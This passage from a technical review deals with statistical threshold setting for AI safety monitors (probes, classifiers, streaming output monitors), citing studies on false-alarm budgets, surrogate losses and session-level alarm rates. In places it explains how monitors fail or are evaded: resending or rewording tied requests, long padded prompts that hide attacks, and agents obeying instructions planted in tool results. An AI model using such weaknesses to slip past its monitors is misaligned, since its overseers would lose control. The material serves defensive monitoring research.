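The proof of the lemma assumed that some cutoff uses up the budget exactly, but there may be no such cutoff when many exchanges have the same score. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate emails for signs of phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10. To keep GPT-4o's false-alarm rate within 1%, the researchers had to use a cutoff that flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and detected 56% of phishing emails. A lower cutoff detected 89% of phishing emails but flagged 1.5% of legitimate ones.

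When the researchers used a validation set to choose an ordinary threshold for Claude's scores, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the rate on new emails was 4%. Two standard recalibration methods made no difference, because they relabelled the 11 score values without separating any of the tied emails. A threshold from the stricter method reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.8%, but it also reduced detection from 94% to 88%.

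In its full form, the Neyman-Pearson lemma handles ties by flagging exchanges at the tied score with a fixed probability, set to use up the rest of the false-alarm budget. This raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 80%, with an average false-alarm rate of 1.1%, but 17% of decisions then depended on a random number.

Kramár and colleagues' warning about resending requests applies here, because a tied harmful request that the system flags 90% of the time has a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts. The operator could derive the random number from the text of the request, so that identical requests always got the same decision, but an attacker could get a new number by changing a word. Finer scores are a better solution. When Bista and colleagues averaged three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers, they got 105 different scores and detected 73% of the unwanted emails at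 a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

Activation probes produce almost continuous scores, so most of their ties come from rounding. If a system stores sigmoid scores to three decimal places, every logit above about 7.6 becomes 1.000. Storing the logit at full precision avoids this. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which describes monitors that warn when an agent is about to fail its task, reports a similar fault. The system compared scores with the threshold using too few digits, so it raised alarms on scores equal to the threshold, which inflated the false-alarm rate. With the fault corrected and a 10% budget, 25 of 48 test runs raised no alarms. Too many successful tasks had reached the highest risk level, so any threshold that met the budget had to be above that level.

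### Harmful exchanges in the benign sample

Operators often take their benign examples from ordinary traffic, which will include a few unnoticed attacks. Attacks tend to score high, so they push the threshold up. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) examined this with the same two bell curves in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*. If 15% of the supposedly benign examples are harmful, the threshold for a 5% budget rises from 1.64 to about 2.52. The true false-alarm rate is then 0.6%, well within the budget, but the detection rate falls from 64% to 30%.

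Real traffic contains far fewer attacks than that. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, attacks have almost no effect on a 1% budget, but a probe that detects 90% of them will use nearly a fifth of a 0.05% budget on correct alarms. Small samples are even more vulnerable. A sample of 5,990 exchanges has a 45% chance of containing at least one attack, and with so few examples the threshold is the highest score in the sample, so a single attack could set the threshold.

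Yao and colleagues adjust the umbrella algorithm to allow for mislabelled examples. Their method needs a lower bound on the amount of mislabelling. An unbiased estimate isn't safe, because it will sometimes be too high. When it is, the correction lowers the threshold too far and the false-alarm rate exceeds the budget. Zhang and colleagues note that the correction achieves little if the bound is far below the true amount.

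Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the mislabelling from the data. They show that this is impossible without further assumptions, because different combinations of true classes and labelling errors can produce the same data. They therefore assume that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of chosen features, much as in logistic regression. Both methods also assume that labelling errors occur at random within each class. Labellers of harmful content probably make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, so neither correction is fully reliable here.

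A simpler remedy for a probe is to have people read the few dozen highest-scoring held-out examples and remove the real attacks, since only the highest scores affect the threshold. They have to keep the harmless exchanges that look suspicious, because those cause the false alarms in use, and the threshold would be too low without them.

### Budgets that hold only on average

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to set thresholds for monitors that check a language model's output as the model writes it. If *a* of the *n* benign examples score above the threshold, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

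(*a* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 accounts for the next benign exchange, which might also score above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is then at most α on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 1,000 examples and a 1% budget, the method allows nine alarms in the sample, compared with four under the umbrella algorithm. It also needs fewer examples, with a minimum of 99 for a 1% budget and 1,999 for 0.05%.

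But an operator has only one calibration set, which may be an unlucky one. In the example with nine alarms, the true rate would exceed 1% for about 46% of possible calibration sets. Liu and colleagues object to this kind of guarantee for this reason and prefer one that holds with high probability.

Schirmer and colleagues tested both a high-probability version and one that holds on average. Their high-probability version gives the same type of guarantee as the umbrella algorithm but calculates the bound differently. Both versions kept false alarms within the target in tests on detecting mistakes in mathematical solutions and detecting harmful conversations. In the mathematics tests, the version that holds on average caught more mistakes, as its lower threshold would suggest.

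Detection depended heavily on the score. The detection rate was close to 100% on the FineHarm data set, where the researchers had trained the classifier on the data set's own training examples. On conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming, it stayed below 80% with Llama Guard, an off-the-shelf safety classifier. The researchers also tried a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. When about 30% of correct mathematical solutions set off an alarm, this signal caught about half of the wrong ones, while a separate checking model caught over 90%. A trained probe may still work well, since it can use much more of the hidden state, but these results show that a monitor with a weak score can stay within its false-alarm budget and still miss much of what it should catch.

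For a busy public service, a false-alarm budget that holds on average is often enough. Harmful content is so rare that when the budget is well above the base rate, nearly every alarm is false. The operator can therefore soon tell from the live alarm rate whether the threshold is too low, and raise it. High-probability control is worth the lost detection when a company has promised customers a limit before launch, or when a probe covers a field with little traffic.

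### Which error to cap

Statisticians who use the Neyman-Pearson approach usually cap the more serious error. In cancer diagnosis, they limit the share of patients whom the test wrongly declares healthy. Liu and colleagues limit the share of harmful compounds that pass as safe. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) limits the share of fires that a camera-based alarm fails to report. By the same reasoning, a monitor for weapons-related requests should cap misses, but most developers cap false alarms instead.

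Fixing the false-alarm rate is more practical than fixing the miss rate because benign exchanges are plentiful and few people rewrite a harmless request to set off an alarm. Harmful examples are scarce, and a limit on misses applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Alfano and colleagues' probe, for instance, missed harmful sessions from deployment more than three times as often as synthetic ones. Attackers, unlike tumours or fires, also change their behaviour to get past a detector.

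*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves an extreme version of this point. Suppose a system finds out whether an output was bad only if it lets the output through, and an adversary can change the traffic at will. Then no method that ever lets anything through can guarantee a limit on the share of bad outputs among those it passes, because the adversary can make the first one bad. Real attackers have less power, so a limit on misses can still be useful, but only to the extent that future attacks resemble past ones.

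Having little data also restricts how tight such a limit can be. Tong and colleagues tried to predict mass killings by governments from 6,365 observations, of which only 60 preceded a killing. Holding out half of those 60 leaves 30, too few for a 5% limit on misses with 95% confidence. They suggested a 20% limit with 90% confidence, for users willing to accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

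The number of false alarms may be the biggest obstacle. With the two bell curves, capping misses at 5% means flagging 36% of benign exchanges, or 3.6 million in a service that handles 10 million. A 1% cap means flagging 63%. Schirmer and colleagues could also keep missed mistakes in mathematical solutions within a low limit, but the false-alarm rate was high.

The best argument against fixing only a false-alarm budget is that it doesn't limit missed attacks, which are the more serious error. The imaginary probe stays within its 0.05% budget but misses 90% of attacks. An operator who reports only that the probe is within budget leaves out that it is close to having no monitor. Even though future attacks are uncertain, a limit on the miss rate for known attacks is better than no limit.

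An operator can cap false alarms and still consider misses the worse error. The 1% budget in the first table implies that a miss is about 700 times as bad as a false alarm. The operator caps false alarms because theirs is the error rate that can be guaranteed with the available data. The operator can still set a minimum detection rate on recent red-team attacks and reject any monitor that can't reach it within the budget. Bista and colleagues did this with GPT-4o's phishing scores, judging the model unfit for a 1% budget because its detection rate was 56%, although its threshold was valid. If no monitor passes, the operator has to either improve the probe or loosen the budget and accept a higher implied cost ratio.

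A cap on misses makes more sense when alarms cause little disruption and the harmful class is stable, as in screening for a fixed list of known toxins. It can also suit a probe whose alarms only trigger a second check. If the means of the two bell curves were four standard deviations apart instead of two, the probe could cap misses at 1% by flagging 4.7% of benign exchanges, close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's first-stage probe flags. Attackers would still adapt, so the operator would have to collect new attacks and recalculate the threshold regularly.

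## How the training loss affects the trade-off

Training determines a probe's ROC curve, and the threshold picks a point on it. A developer who considers misses worse than false alarms, or the reverse, can also build that preference into training by changing the loss, the number that training minimizes. This can change which trade-offs are available, because real probes are simple and their training data are limited. With a flexible enough probe and unlimited data, changing the loss would achieve nothing that moving the threshold couldn't.

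### Why training uses a stand-in for errors

The most direct loss adds up the probe's mistakes on the training examples, counting worse mistakes more heavily. This total is hard to minimize because it changes only when an example crosses the threshold. A small change to the probe's weights usually leaves it the same, so the training algorithm has no information about which changes would help.

Developers minimise a surrogate loss, which changes smoothly with the monitor's score, *s*. The usual choice is logistic loss, which is −ln *s* for a harmful example and −ln(1 − *s*) for a benign one. A harmful example that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30.

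A low surrogate loss is useful only if it leads to good decisions. In 2006, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe worked out when it does, for the case where false positives and false negatives are weighted equally. They called a surrogate calibrated if minimising it gives a positive logit to every exchange that is more likely harmful than not, and a negative logit to every exchange that is more likely benign. This differs from having calibrated probabilities, and a loss can have this property without producing probabilities.

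Scott (2018), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, extended the idea to unequal costs. The cost rule says to raise an alarm when the probability of harm, *p*, exceeds

*q* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

A surrogate is calibrated for these costs if, for every *p* other than *q*, every wrong logit gives a higher expected loss than the best logit. A logit is wrong if it is zero or negative when *p* is above *q*, or zero or positive when *p* is below *q*.

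The test is simple for convex losses, whose graphs never bend downwards. Let ℓ₁ be the loss on a harmful example and ℓ₀ the loss on a benign one, both as functions of the logit. The surrogate is calibrated exactly when ℓ₁ is falling at zero, ℓ₀ is rising there, and their slopes satisfy

*q* × ℓ₁′(0) + (1 − *q*) × ℓ₀′(0) = 0

Training on harmful examples raises the logit, and training on benign ones lowers it. The equation requires these two effects to cancel at a logit of zero when the probability of harm is exactly *q*. Any surrogate loss calibrated for equal costs satisfies the equation once the developer multiplies the loss on harmful examples by c_FN and the loss on benign ones by c_FP.

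Scott also proved a bound on how much an imperfectly trained probe can cost:

ψ(excess cost) ≤ excess loss

Excess cost is the probe's expected cost per exchange minus the lowest possible, in units where one miss and one false alarm together cost 1. Excess loss is the probe's expected surrogate loss minus the lowest possible. The function ψ starts at zero, and its shape depends on the choice of surrogate loss. If the surrogate is calibrated, ψ keeps rising, so reducing the excess loss to zero also reduces the excess cost to zero. If it isn't calibrated, the bound doesn't guarantee this.

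For weighted hinge loss, described below, ψ(*x*) = *x*. For weighted logistic loss, ψ is roughly quadratic near zero, so the excess loss must be a hundred times smaller to make the bound on excess cost ten times smaller. This is hard to achieve when harm is rare. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a cost ratio of 1,000, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an excess cost of at most 0.0001. The bound falls below that only if the excess loss is less than about 0.7% of the loss of a probe that gives every exchange the same score. Calibration is therefore useful for rejecting badly designed losses, but the bound is little help in predicting how well a particular probe will work.

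### What weighting does to logistic loss

For exchanges whose probability of harm is *p*, the expected cost-weighted logistic loss is

−c_FN × *p* × ln *s* − c_FP × (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *s*)

Raising the logit slightly changes the first term at a rate of −c_FN × *p* × (1 − *s*) and the second at a rate of c_FP × (1 − *p*) × *s*. At the minimum these rates add up to zero, so

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (c_FN × *p*) / (c_FP × (1 − *p*))

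Taking logarithms gives the best logit:

*z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + ln(c_FN / c_FP)

The first term is the logit that unweighted training would give, and the second is the same for every exchange. The sum is zero when *p* / (1 − *p*) equals c_FP / c_FN, or equivalently when *p* equals *q*. With a cost ratio of 1,000, an exchange with a 0.1% chance of being harmful has log odds of −6.9, and weighting adds 6.9, so it scores 0.5 although it is almost certainly harmless. The real probability can be recovered by subtracting 6.9 from the logit before converting it to a probability.

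In this ideal case, weighting adds a constant to every logit, so the order of the exchanges and the ROC curve do not change. The developer could have got the same classifications by training without weights and moving the threshold from 0 to −6.9.

These formulas assume that harmful examples appear in the training data at their real base rate. In balanced training data, harmful examples already count far more than they would in real traffic. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the correct weight on harmful examples relative to benign ones in balanced data is 1,000 / 9,999, or about 0.1, so the developer should weight benign examples about ten times as heavily. Multiplying the loss on harmful examples by 1,000 would treat one miss as being as bad as about 10 million false alarms.

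Scott describes the reverse mistake of choosing class weights to compensate for unbalanced data. Weights that do this well need not match the costs of the two errors, so the resulting loss is usually not calibrated for those costs.

### Hinge loss and uneven margins

Hinge loss, the loss behind support vector machines, is max(0, 1 − *z*) for a harmful example and max(0, 1 + *z*) for a benign one. With cost weights, the expected loss is piecewise linear, and its minimum is either at a logit of −1, where it equals 2 × c_FN × *p*, or at a logit of 1, where it equals 2 × c_FP × (1 − *p*). The loss at 1 is lower exactly when *p* exceeds *q*, so minimizing the loss gives the right decision.

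However, the ideal logits don't preserve the probability of harm. With a cost ratio of 1,000, the best logit is 1 both for an exchange with a 0.2% chance of being harmful and for one with a 99% chance. If the operator later decides that a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm, no threshold on these ideal logits can separate the two exchanges, and the developer has to retrain. A real linear probe would give them different logits, but not necessarily in order of probability.

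Uneven-margin losses are another way to treat the classes differently. If φ(*z*) is the loss on a harmful example, the loss on a benign one is βφ(−γ*z*), where γ scales the logit and β scales the result. Researchers have found that these losses sometimes help support vector machines and other methods handle unbalanced data or unequal costs. Scott showed that if φ is convex and decreasing at zero, adding the usual cost weights gives a calibrated loss only if β = 1/γ.

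This condition is needed because stretching the logit by γ makes the benign loss γ times as steep at zero, and β has to cancel that. If a developer sets γ to 2 and leaves β at 1, benign examples get twice the intended weight at the boundary. A loss meant for a cost ratio of 1,000 then puts the boundary where it should be for a ratio of 500. For losses that are not convex, even β = 1/γ can fail. Scott's example is a sigmoid-shaped loss with γ = 2 and β = ½. Without cost weights, its boundary should be at a probability of 0.5, but it is at about 0.376.

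### Where the guarantee stops

Calibration theory compares a probe with the best possible classifier of any form (formally, any measurable function). But a linear probe on one layer can only draw a flat boundary through activation space. If the ideal boundary is curved, the probe will make some errors, and the class weights used in training influence where they occur.

Suppose a probe uses two features, how evasive the phrasing is and how technical the vocabulary is. Both average 0 for benign exchanges and 3 for harmful ones, and within each class they are independent and normally distributed. Benign exchanges vary more in technicality (a standard deviation of 2) than in evasiveness (1), because the traffic includes both chemists and people asking for recipes. For harmful exchanges, the standard deviation is 1 for technicality and 2 for evasiveness.

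Squared-error loss, (1 − *z*)² for harmful examples and (1 + *z*)² for benign ones, is also calibrated, and it gives a formula for the best linear probe. Each feature's weight is proportional to the difference between its harmful and benign averages, divided by the class-weighted sum of its variances. If benign examples count ten times as much as harmful ones, evasiveness gets a weight proportional to 1 / (10 × 1 + 1 × 4), or 1/14, and technicality gets one proportional to 1 / (10 × 4 + 1 × 1), or 1/41. With equal class weights, both get weights proportional to 1/5.

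The table compares three probes. In each column, every probe has its own threshold, set to use up the same false-alarm budget.

| Weight on benign : harmful examples | Weight on evasiveness : technicality | Detection, 1% budget | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 20% budget |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 : 1 | 1 : 0.34 | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 64% | 85% | 97% |
| 1 : 10 | 0.34 : 1 | 28% | 71% | 97% |

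The first probe detects 72% of harmful exchanges within a 1% budget, which the equally weighted probe cannot do at any threshold. The first probe does better because it relies less on technicality, the feature that makes harmless chemists look suspicious. At a 20% budget, however, it is the worst of the three. The earlier calculation also gave the 10 : 1 weighting for a cost ratio of 1,000 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A developer who puts the extra weight on harmful examples because they think misses are terrible gets the probe in the bottom row.

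Logistic loss has no such simple formula, but by symmetry it gives the same direction as squared error when the classes have equal weights. It also tilts towards the same extremes when one class's weight becomes very large. If each feature varies equally in both classes, the class weights do not affect the direction, and reweighting only moves the threshold.

Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao and Mehryar Mohri's work on H-consistency deals with restricted classes, where H is the set of probes that training can produce. Their bounds compare a probe with the best one in H, but include an extra term, the minimisability gap. This is the lowest average loss that a single probe in H can achieve across all exchanges, minus the average loss if each exchange could have its own best probe from H.

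If a linear probe's weights can be any size, H contains a probe that gives any chosen exchange any chosen logit. The gap is then the entire loss caused by restricting the probe to be linear, and the bound is no stronger than one that ignores H. The bound can be stronger when the developer limits the size of the weights. A developer can use these results to identify what more data can't fix, but not to find which class weights will work best.

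A more flexible probe can reduce the gap, as Alfano and colleagues' recurrent probe does by combining evidence across tokens. Better features can also help. When little compute is available, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* recommends probing the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the hidden state as a longer list of mostly inactive features. These probes did better than probes on raw activations.

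Cost weights can have little effect when training data are limited. A linear probe has one weight for every activation it reads, so a probe on all layers of a large model can have hundreds of thousands of weights. With fewer training examples than weights, a linear probe can usually separate the two classes perfectly. Training can then push the loss on every example towards zero by making the probe's weights larger, and the cost weights multiply numbers that are already almost zero. The cost weights still matter if the developer stops training early or penalises large probe weights. They also matter if the labels are probabilities, because the loss then can't reach zero. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on such soft labels, produced by a larger classifier, though ordinary labels worked about as well.

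### Losses for streams of tokens

The theory so far treats an exchange as one example with one score. But a probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it scores every token, while the label usually covers the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text, and only one turns harmful. Ordinary logistic loss on every token pushes the scores in the shared opening towards 0.5, because one of its two copies is labelled "harmful". A monitor that can stop the answer at any token would then be close to raising an alarm before any harmful text appeared.

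To deal with this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens during training, so that one stray token had little effect. They also weighted each position's loss by exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the logit, divided by the sum of these values over all positions. The temperature *T*, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits.

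In an exchange with three positions whose smoothed logits are 4, 0 and −4, the weights are about 98%, 2% and 0.03%. If the exchange is benign, its loss is 3.96, compared with 1.58 for a plain average. If it is harmful, its loss is only 0.03. The formula is the same for both classes, but one high score is enough to make the loss small for a harmful exchange and large for a benign one. This matches how the monitor is used, since a single alarm stops the answer. It also lets the probe give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange while adding almost nothing to the loss.

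The researchers tested the changes on recorded jailbreaks, with each probe's threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Either change alone reduced the number of missed attacks, and both together reduced it the most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse, as did a loss based on the highest score so far, even when training introduced it gradually. The researchers suggest that a pure maximum is hard to train because only one position at a time affects the weights.

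Alfano and colleagues came closer to using a pure maximum. They divided sessions into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. As the temperature approaches zero, the softmax-weighted loss becomes ordinary logistic loss on the chunk's highest logit. In a benign chunk, this is the logit most likely to cause a false alarm. Each chunk has a single highest logit, so Scott's condition on class weights applies to it directly.

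The main probe used a temperature of 0.1, which gives a position about 148 times the weight of one whose logit is 0.5 lower. At a temperature of 1, it would get 1.6 times the weight. In a search over temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for six probe designs, 0.1 was best for three, 0.3 for two and 0.5 for one, so the evidence doesn't favour making the loss as sharp as possible. Four of the designs worked best without smoothing, though the only alternative in the search was a four-token window.

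The labels mattered more than the loss. Alfano and colleagues trained matched pairs of probes, one on chunk labels and one on a single label per session, and measured the area under the ROC curve up to a 10% false-alarm rate, rescaled so that chance is 0.5. On user requests, the chunk-trained probes scored 0.89 to 0.90 and the session-trained probes 0.60 to 0.65. On whole sessions, the session-trained probes scored slightly higher, at 0.95 to 0.96 compared with about 0.94 to 0.95. A developer who wants to block one harmful step and let the rest of a session continue therefore needs chunk labels, while session labels are enough for a monitor that only flags sessions for review.

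A training loss that concentrates on the highest scores may cause false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that it teaches probes to react to a few alarming words, which biologists and chemists also use. The paper replaces softmax weighting with an average over the eight highest-scoring windows and, on benign exchanges only, adds a penalty for uneven scores among suspicious passages.

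In tests on chemical weapons, they measured AUROC with the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale, which emphasises low rates.

| Training loss | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax-weighted | 78.9% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Average of top eight windows | 81.0% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
| The same, with the penalty on benign exchanges | 81.7% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| The same, with the penalty on all exchanges | 81.0% | 74.7% | 77.0% |

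The last two rows support treating the classes differently. Evidence of harm can be scattered across an exchange, for instance in a request and a later follow-up, and the penalty suppresses some of it. But the differences are small. On Llama 3.1, the standard deviation between runs with the new loss was more than two points, about as large as the whole improvement.

The explanation is also incomplete. Successive 16-token windows overlap almost entirely, so one stray token raises the scores of 16 windows, and averaging the top eight does not filter it out. He and colleagues acknowledge that their probe still has trouble with long professional conversations full of technical terms. Changing which activations the probe used made a larger difference. On the chemical tests, probes using the outputs of the models' feed-forward blocks beat those using the usual hidden state by 6.6 to 12 points.

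### Training for the strict end of the curve

A monitor can also be trained directly for low false-alarm rates. While AUROC compares every harmful example with every benign one, a partial-AUC objective uses only the highest-scoring benign examples, such as the top 10%, and replaces each comparison with a smooth loss. Benign examples that score far below the threshold therefore don't affect the loss.

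Gao tried this on a probe that predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request.

| | Original probe | Trained for false-alarm rates up to 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.934 | 0.918 |
| Detection at the 10% budget | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| False-alarm rate in the test | 8.7% | 6.7% |

The new probe had a lower AUROC but lower false-positive and false-negative rates at the threshold in use. A developer who chose between the probes by AUROC would have picked the wrong one for a 10% budget.

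The method did not work reliably, though. A separate version for a 5% budget reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao gives no cause, but a narrower range may leave fewer benign examples to learn from. With 1,000 benign examples, a 10% range uses 100, a 5% range uses 50, and a 0.1% range would use only one. Gao had also seen the test results before trying the new objective, and calls the experiment a diagnostic. The probes also predicted refusals rather than harmful content, so the experiment is better evidence against choosing probes by AUROC than for training them on partial AUC.

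### Reweighting or moving the threshold

Moving the threshold is a better first step than changing the training loss. It takes no retraining, the operator can reverse it within minutes, and one probe can serve several fields even if the relative harm of misses and false alarms differs between them. Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and benign chunks equal weight in training, although benign chunks outnumbered harmful ones by more than three to one. They relied on the thresholds to control false alarms.

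It is also the right response to some labelling errors. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, showed that random mistakes leave the order of the likelihood ratios unchanged, provided that the labels are right more often than not on average. Only the cutoff changes. If *e*₁ is the share of "harmful" examples that are really benign, *e*₀ is the share of "benign" examples that are really harmful, and γ is the right cutoff for clean data, then the right cutoff for the noisy data is

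(*e*₁ + γ(1 − *e*₁)) / (1 − *e*₀ + γ*e*₀)

If γ is 100, *e*₁ is 5% and *e*₀ is 1%, the cutoff should be about 48. An operator who kept it at 100 would never get an alarm, because no likelihood ratio in the noisy data can exceed 95. The operator can avoid this calculation by setting the threshold from a clean sample of benign traffic. But the result assumes ideal likelihood ratios and purely random errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training with convex losses can fail even under random noise, in which case the probe itself needs correcting.

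Reweighting is worthwhile when it raises the ROC curve at the budget the operator will use. That is most likely when the budget is strict, the probe is simple, and benign and harmful exchanges vary in different ways, as in the two-feature example. A developer can test this by training probes with several weights on benign examples, such as 1, 10 and 100, setting each probe's threshold to meet the same budget on held-out benign data, and comparing their detection rates on held-out attacks. This takes little extra compute, since Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that they could train many probe variants at once on the same freshly computed activations.

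If the detection rates are about equal, the developer should keep the unweighted probe, because its scores are easier to turn into probabilities. In the example, the top two probes differ by eight points at a 1% budget, but with only 100 held-out attacks, chance could easily explain that gap. Choosing the best of several probes also makes its result look better than it is, so the developer should test the chosen probe on attacks that weren't used to choose it.

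A reweighted probe always needs a new threshold because the weights shift its scores. Applying the cost rule to those scores as if they were ordinary probabilities counts the costs twice. If a developer weights harmful examples by 1,000 in training and the operator then flags everything that scores above 0.1%, the monitor treats a miss as a million times as bad as a false alarm.

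## What counts as one false alarm, and whether the budget holds in use

A company that limits false alarms to 1% has to decide whether that means 1% of checks, turns or sessions. A monitor may check a session hundreds of times, so even a low false alarm rate per check can mean that most sessions set off an alarm. The alarm unit, which is whatever counts as one chance of an alarm, should match what an alarm disrupts. The session is the right unit if an alarm ends the session, but the turn is a better choice if an alarm blocks one answer and the user can carry on.

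### From checks to sessions

Suppose a monitor checks a harmless session *n* times, with a false-alarm rate of *p* on each check. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the session is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This is the earlier formula for repeated attacks, with false alarms in place of misses. For a 5% rate per check, Gao calculates a session rate of 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after 20.

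Checks within a session are rarely independent, because they cover the same conversation. Whatever the dependence,

*p* ≤ session rate ≤ *n* × *p*

and the session rate can't exceed 100%. It equals *p* if the same sessions set off the alarm at every check, as might happen to a virologist whose every question looks suspicious. It equals *n* × *p* if no session ever sets off more than one alarm. With ten checks at 5% each, the session rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Testing more individual checks gives a better estimate of *p* but does not narrow that range.

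This matters most for agents. An agent that edits files and runs programs for hours might go through 200 checks. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a session within 1%, however the errors on different checks are correlated, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of 0.005% per check. Confirming a rate that low takes about 60,000 independent benign checks, and checks from the same session don't count as independent.

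Setting the threshold on whole sessions is easier. The operator takes the highest score in each benign session and treats it as one example. A 1% budget then needs at least 299 independent sessions, however closely the checks within each session are related. Schirmer and colleagues do this for single outputs, counting one false alarm if any step of a safe output crosses the threshold. Gao argues that agents may need an even larger unit, because several outputs or retries can belong to one task.

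For a fixed false-alarm budget, detection gets harder as the unit grows to include more checks. Suppose each check's score follows one of the two bell curves from the earlier examples, the checks are independent, and only one covers harmful text. With a budget of 1% per session, the monitor catches that text 37% of the time if the session has one check, 14% if it has ten and 3% if it has 200.

Differences in session length can also make a monitor look better than it is. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for models that control robots, and all 262 failures in its data were episodes that ran to the 220-step time limit. Even a monitor that raised alarms at random would tend to catch these episodes, because they give it the most chances to raise one. A fair test compares harmful and benign sessions of similar length.

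### Very long prompts

A single prompt can also give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues set every probe's threshold on short prompts, then padded ordinary coding requests with public code until the requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe design | Short benign prompts flagged | Very long benign prompts flagged | Very long attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
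| Linear, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention, trained on short prompts | 0.3% | 0% | 87.9% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention in training, single highest tokens in use | 1.88% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Single highest tokens throughout, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest ten-token attention average (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

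The probes that average over the whole prompt raise few false alarms on long inputs, but they miss the attack when harmless code surrounds it. This includes the plain attention probe, although Kramár and colleagues describe attention probes as prone to false alarms on long inputs. The probes that act on the highest score raise many false alarms on long inputs. The rise from 1.12% to 82.1% is what the formula gives for a long prompt made up of about 150 independent short ones. For the selected probe, the equivalent number is less than two.

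Some of these differences may be due to chance. Each row describes whichever of 100 training runs did best on short prompts, and the results of the highest-token designs varied widely between runs. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Testing on long prompts takes far fewer resources, and an operator who expects long inputs should at least do that before fixing a threshold.

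### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao tested whether good probes make usable alarms in four settings. None concerns harmful content in general, but each poses the same statistical problem. The first monitor looks for high-stakes conversations. The second predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. The third predicts whether an agent in the AgentDojo test will obey instructions planted in a tool result it reads. The fourth predicts whether an agent working in web software will fail its task in ST-WebAgentBench.

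In each setting, Gao fitted the monitor on one set of examples and chose the threshold on another. If a benign unit had several scores, only the highest counted. Gao then used the same reasoning as the umbrella algorithm to pick the lowest threshold that kept the false-alarm rate within a budget of 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and fixed that threshold before applying it to the test data. To pass, a monitor also had to detect at least 80% of target cases at both budgets.

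In the table, the first two monitors combine activations with the text, and the other two use activations alone. The figures in brackets are the false-alarm rates in the test.

| Setting | Alarm unit | Benign units for the threshold | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes conversations | One input | 69 | 0.96 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
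| Refusals | One request | 372 | 0.93 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Ten attempts at one case | 100 | 0.80 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | One task template | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

No monitor passed. On AgentDojo, Gao also tried a probe that averaged activations over the whole request. It had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions at least once. At the 10% budget it detected four, with no false alarms. Other monitors exceeded the 10% budget. The main activation probe flagged 14 of 75 benign units (18.7%), and a version that also used the text flagged 15 (20%).

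These results have three separate causes, and each needs a different remedy.

ST-WebAgentBench had no threshold because it had too few benign units, as explained earlier. The high-stakes setting had a milder version of this problem. With 69 benign inputs, the only threshold that met the 5% budget was the highest benign score, and the monitor then used less than a seventh of its budget. More benign data would allow a lower threshold, so the monitor would catch more.

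**Poor separation in the tail.** The refusal setting had plenty of benign requests. When Gao dropped the safety margin and matched the observed rate to the 5% budget, detection rose only to 75%, because too many benign requests scored as high as the ones the model would refuse. Only a better monitor can fix this. The AgentDojo probe with the AUROC of 0.92 is a more extreme case. It ranked most attempts correctly, but the threshold had to be set at the highest-scoring safe attempts, and the unsafe ones did not score above them.

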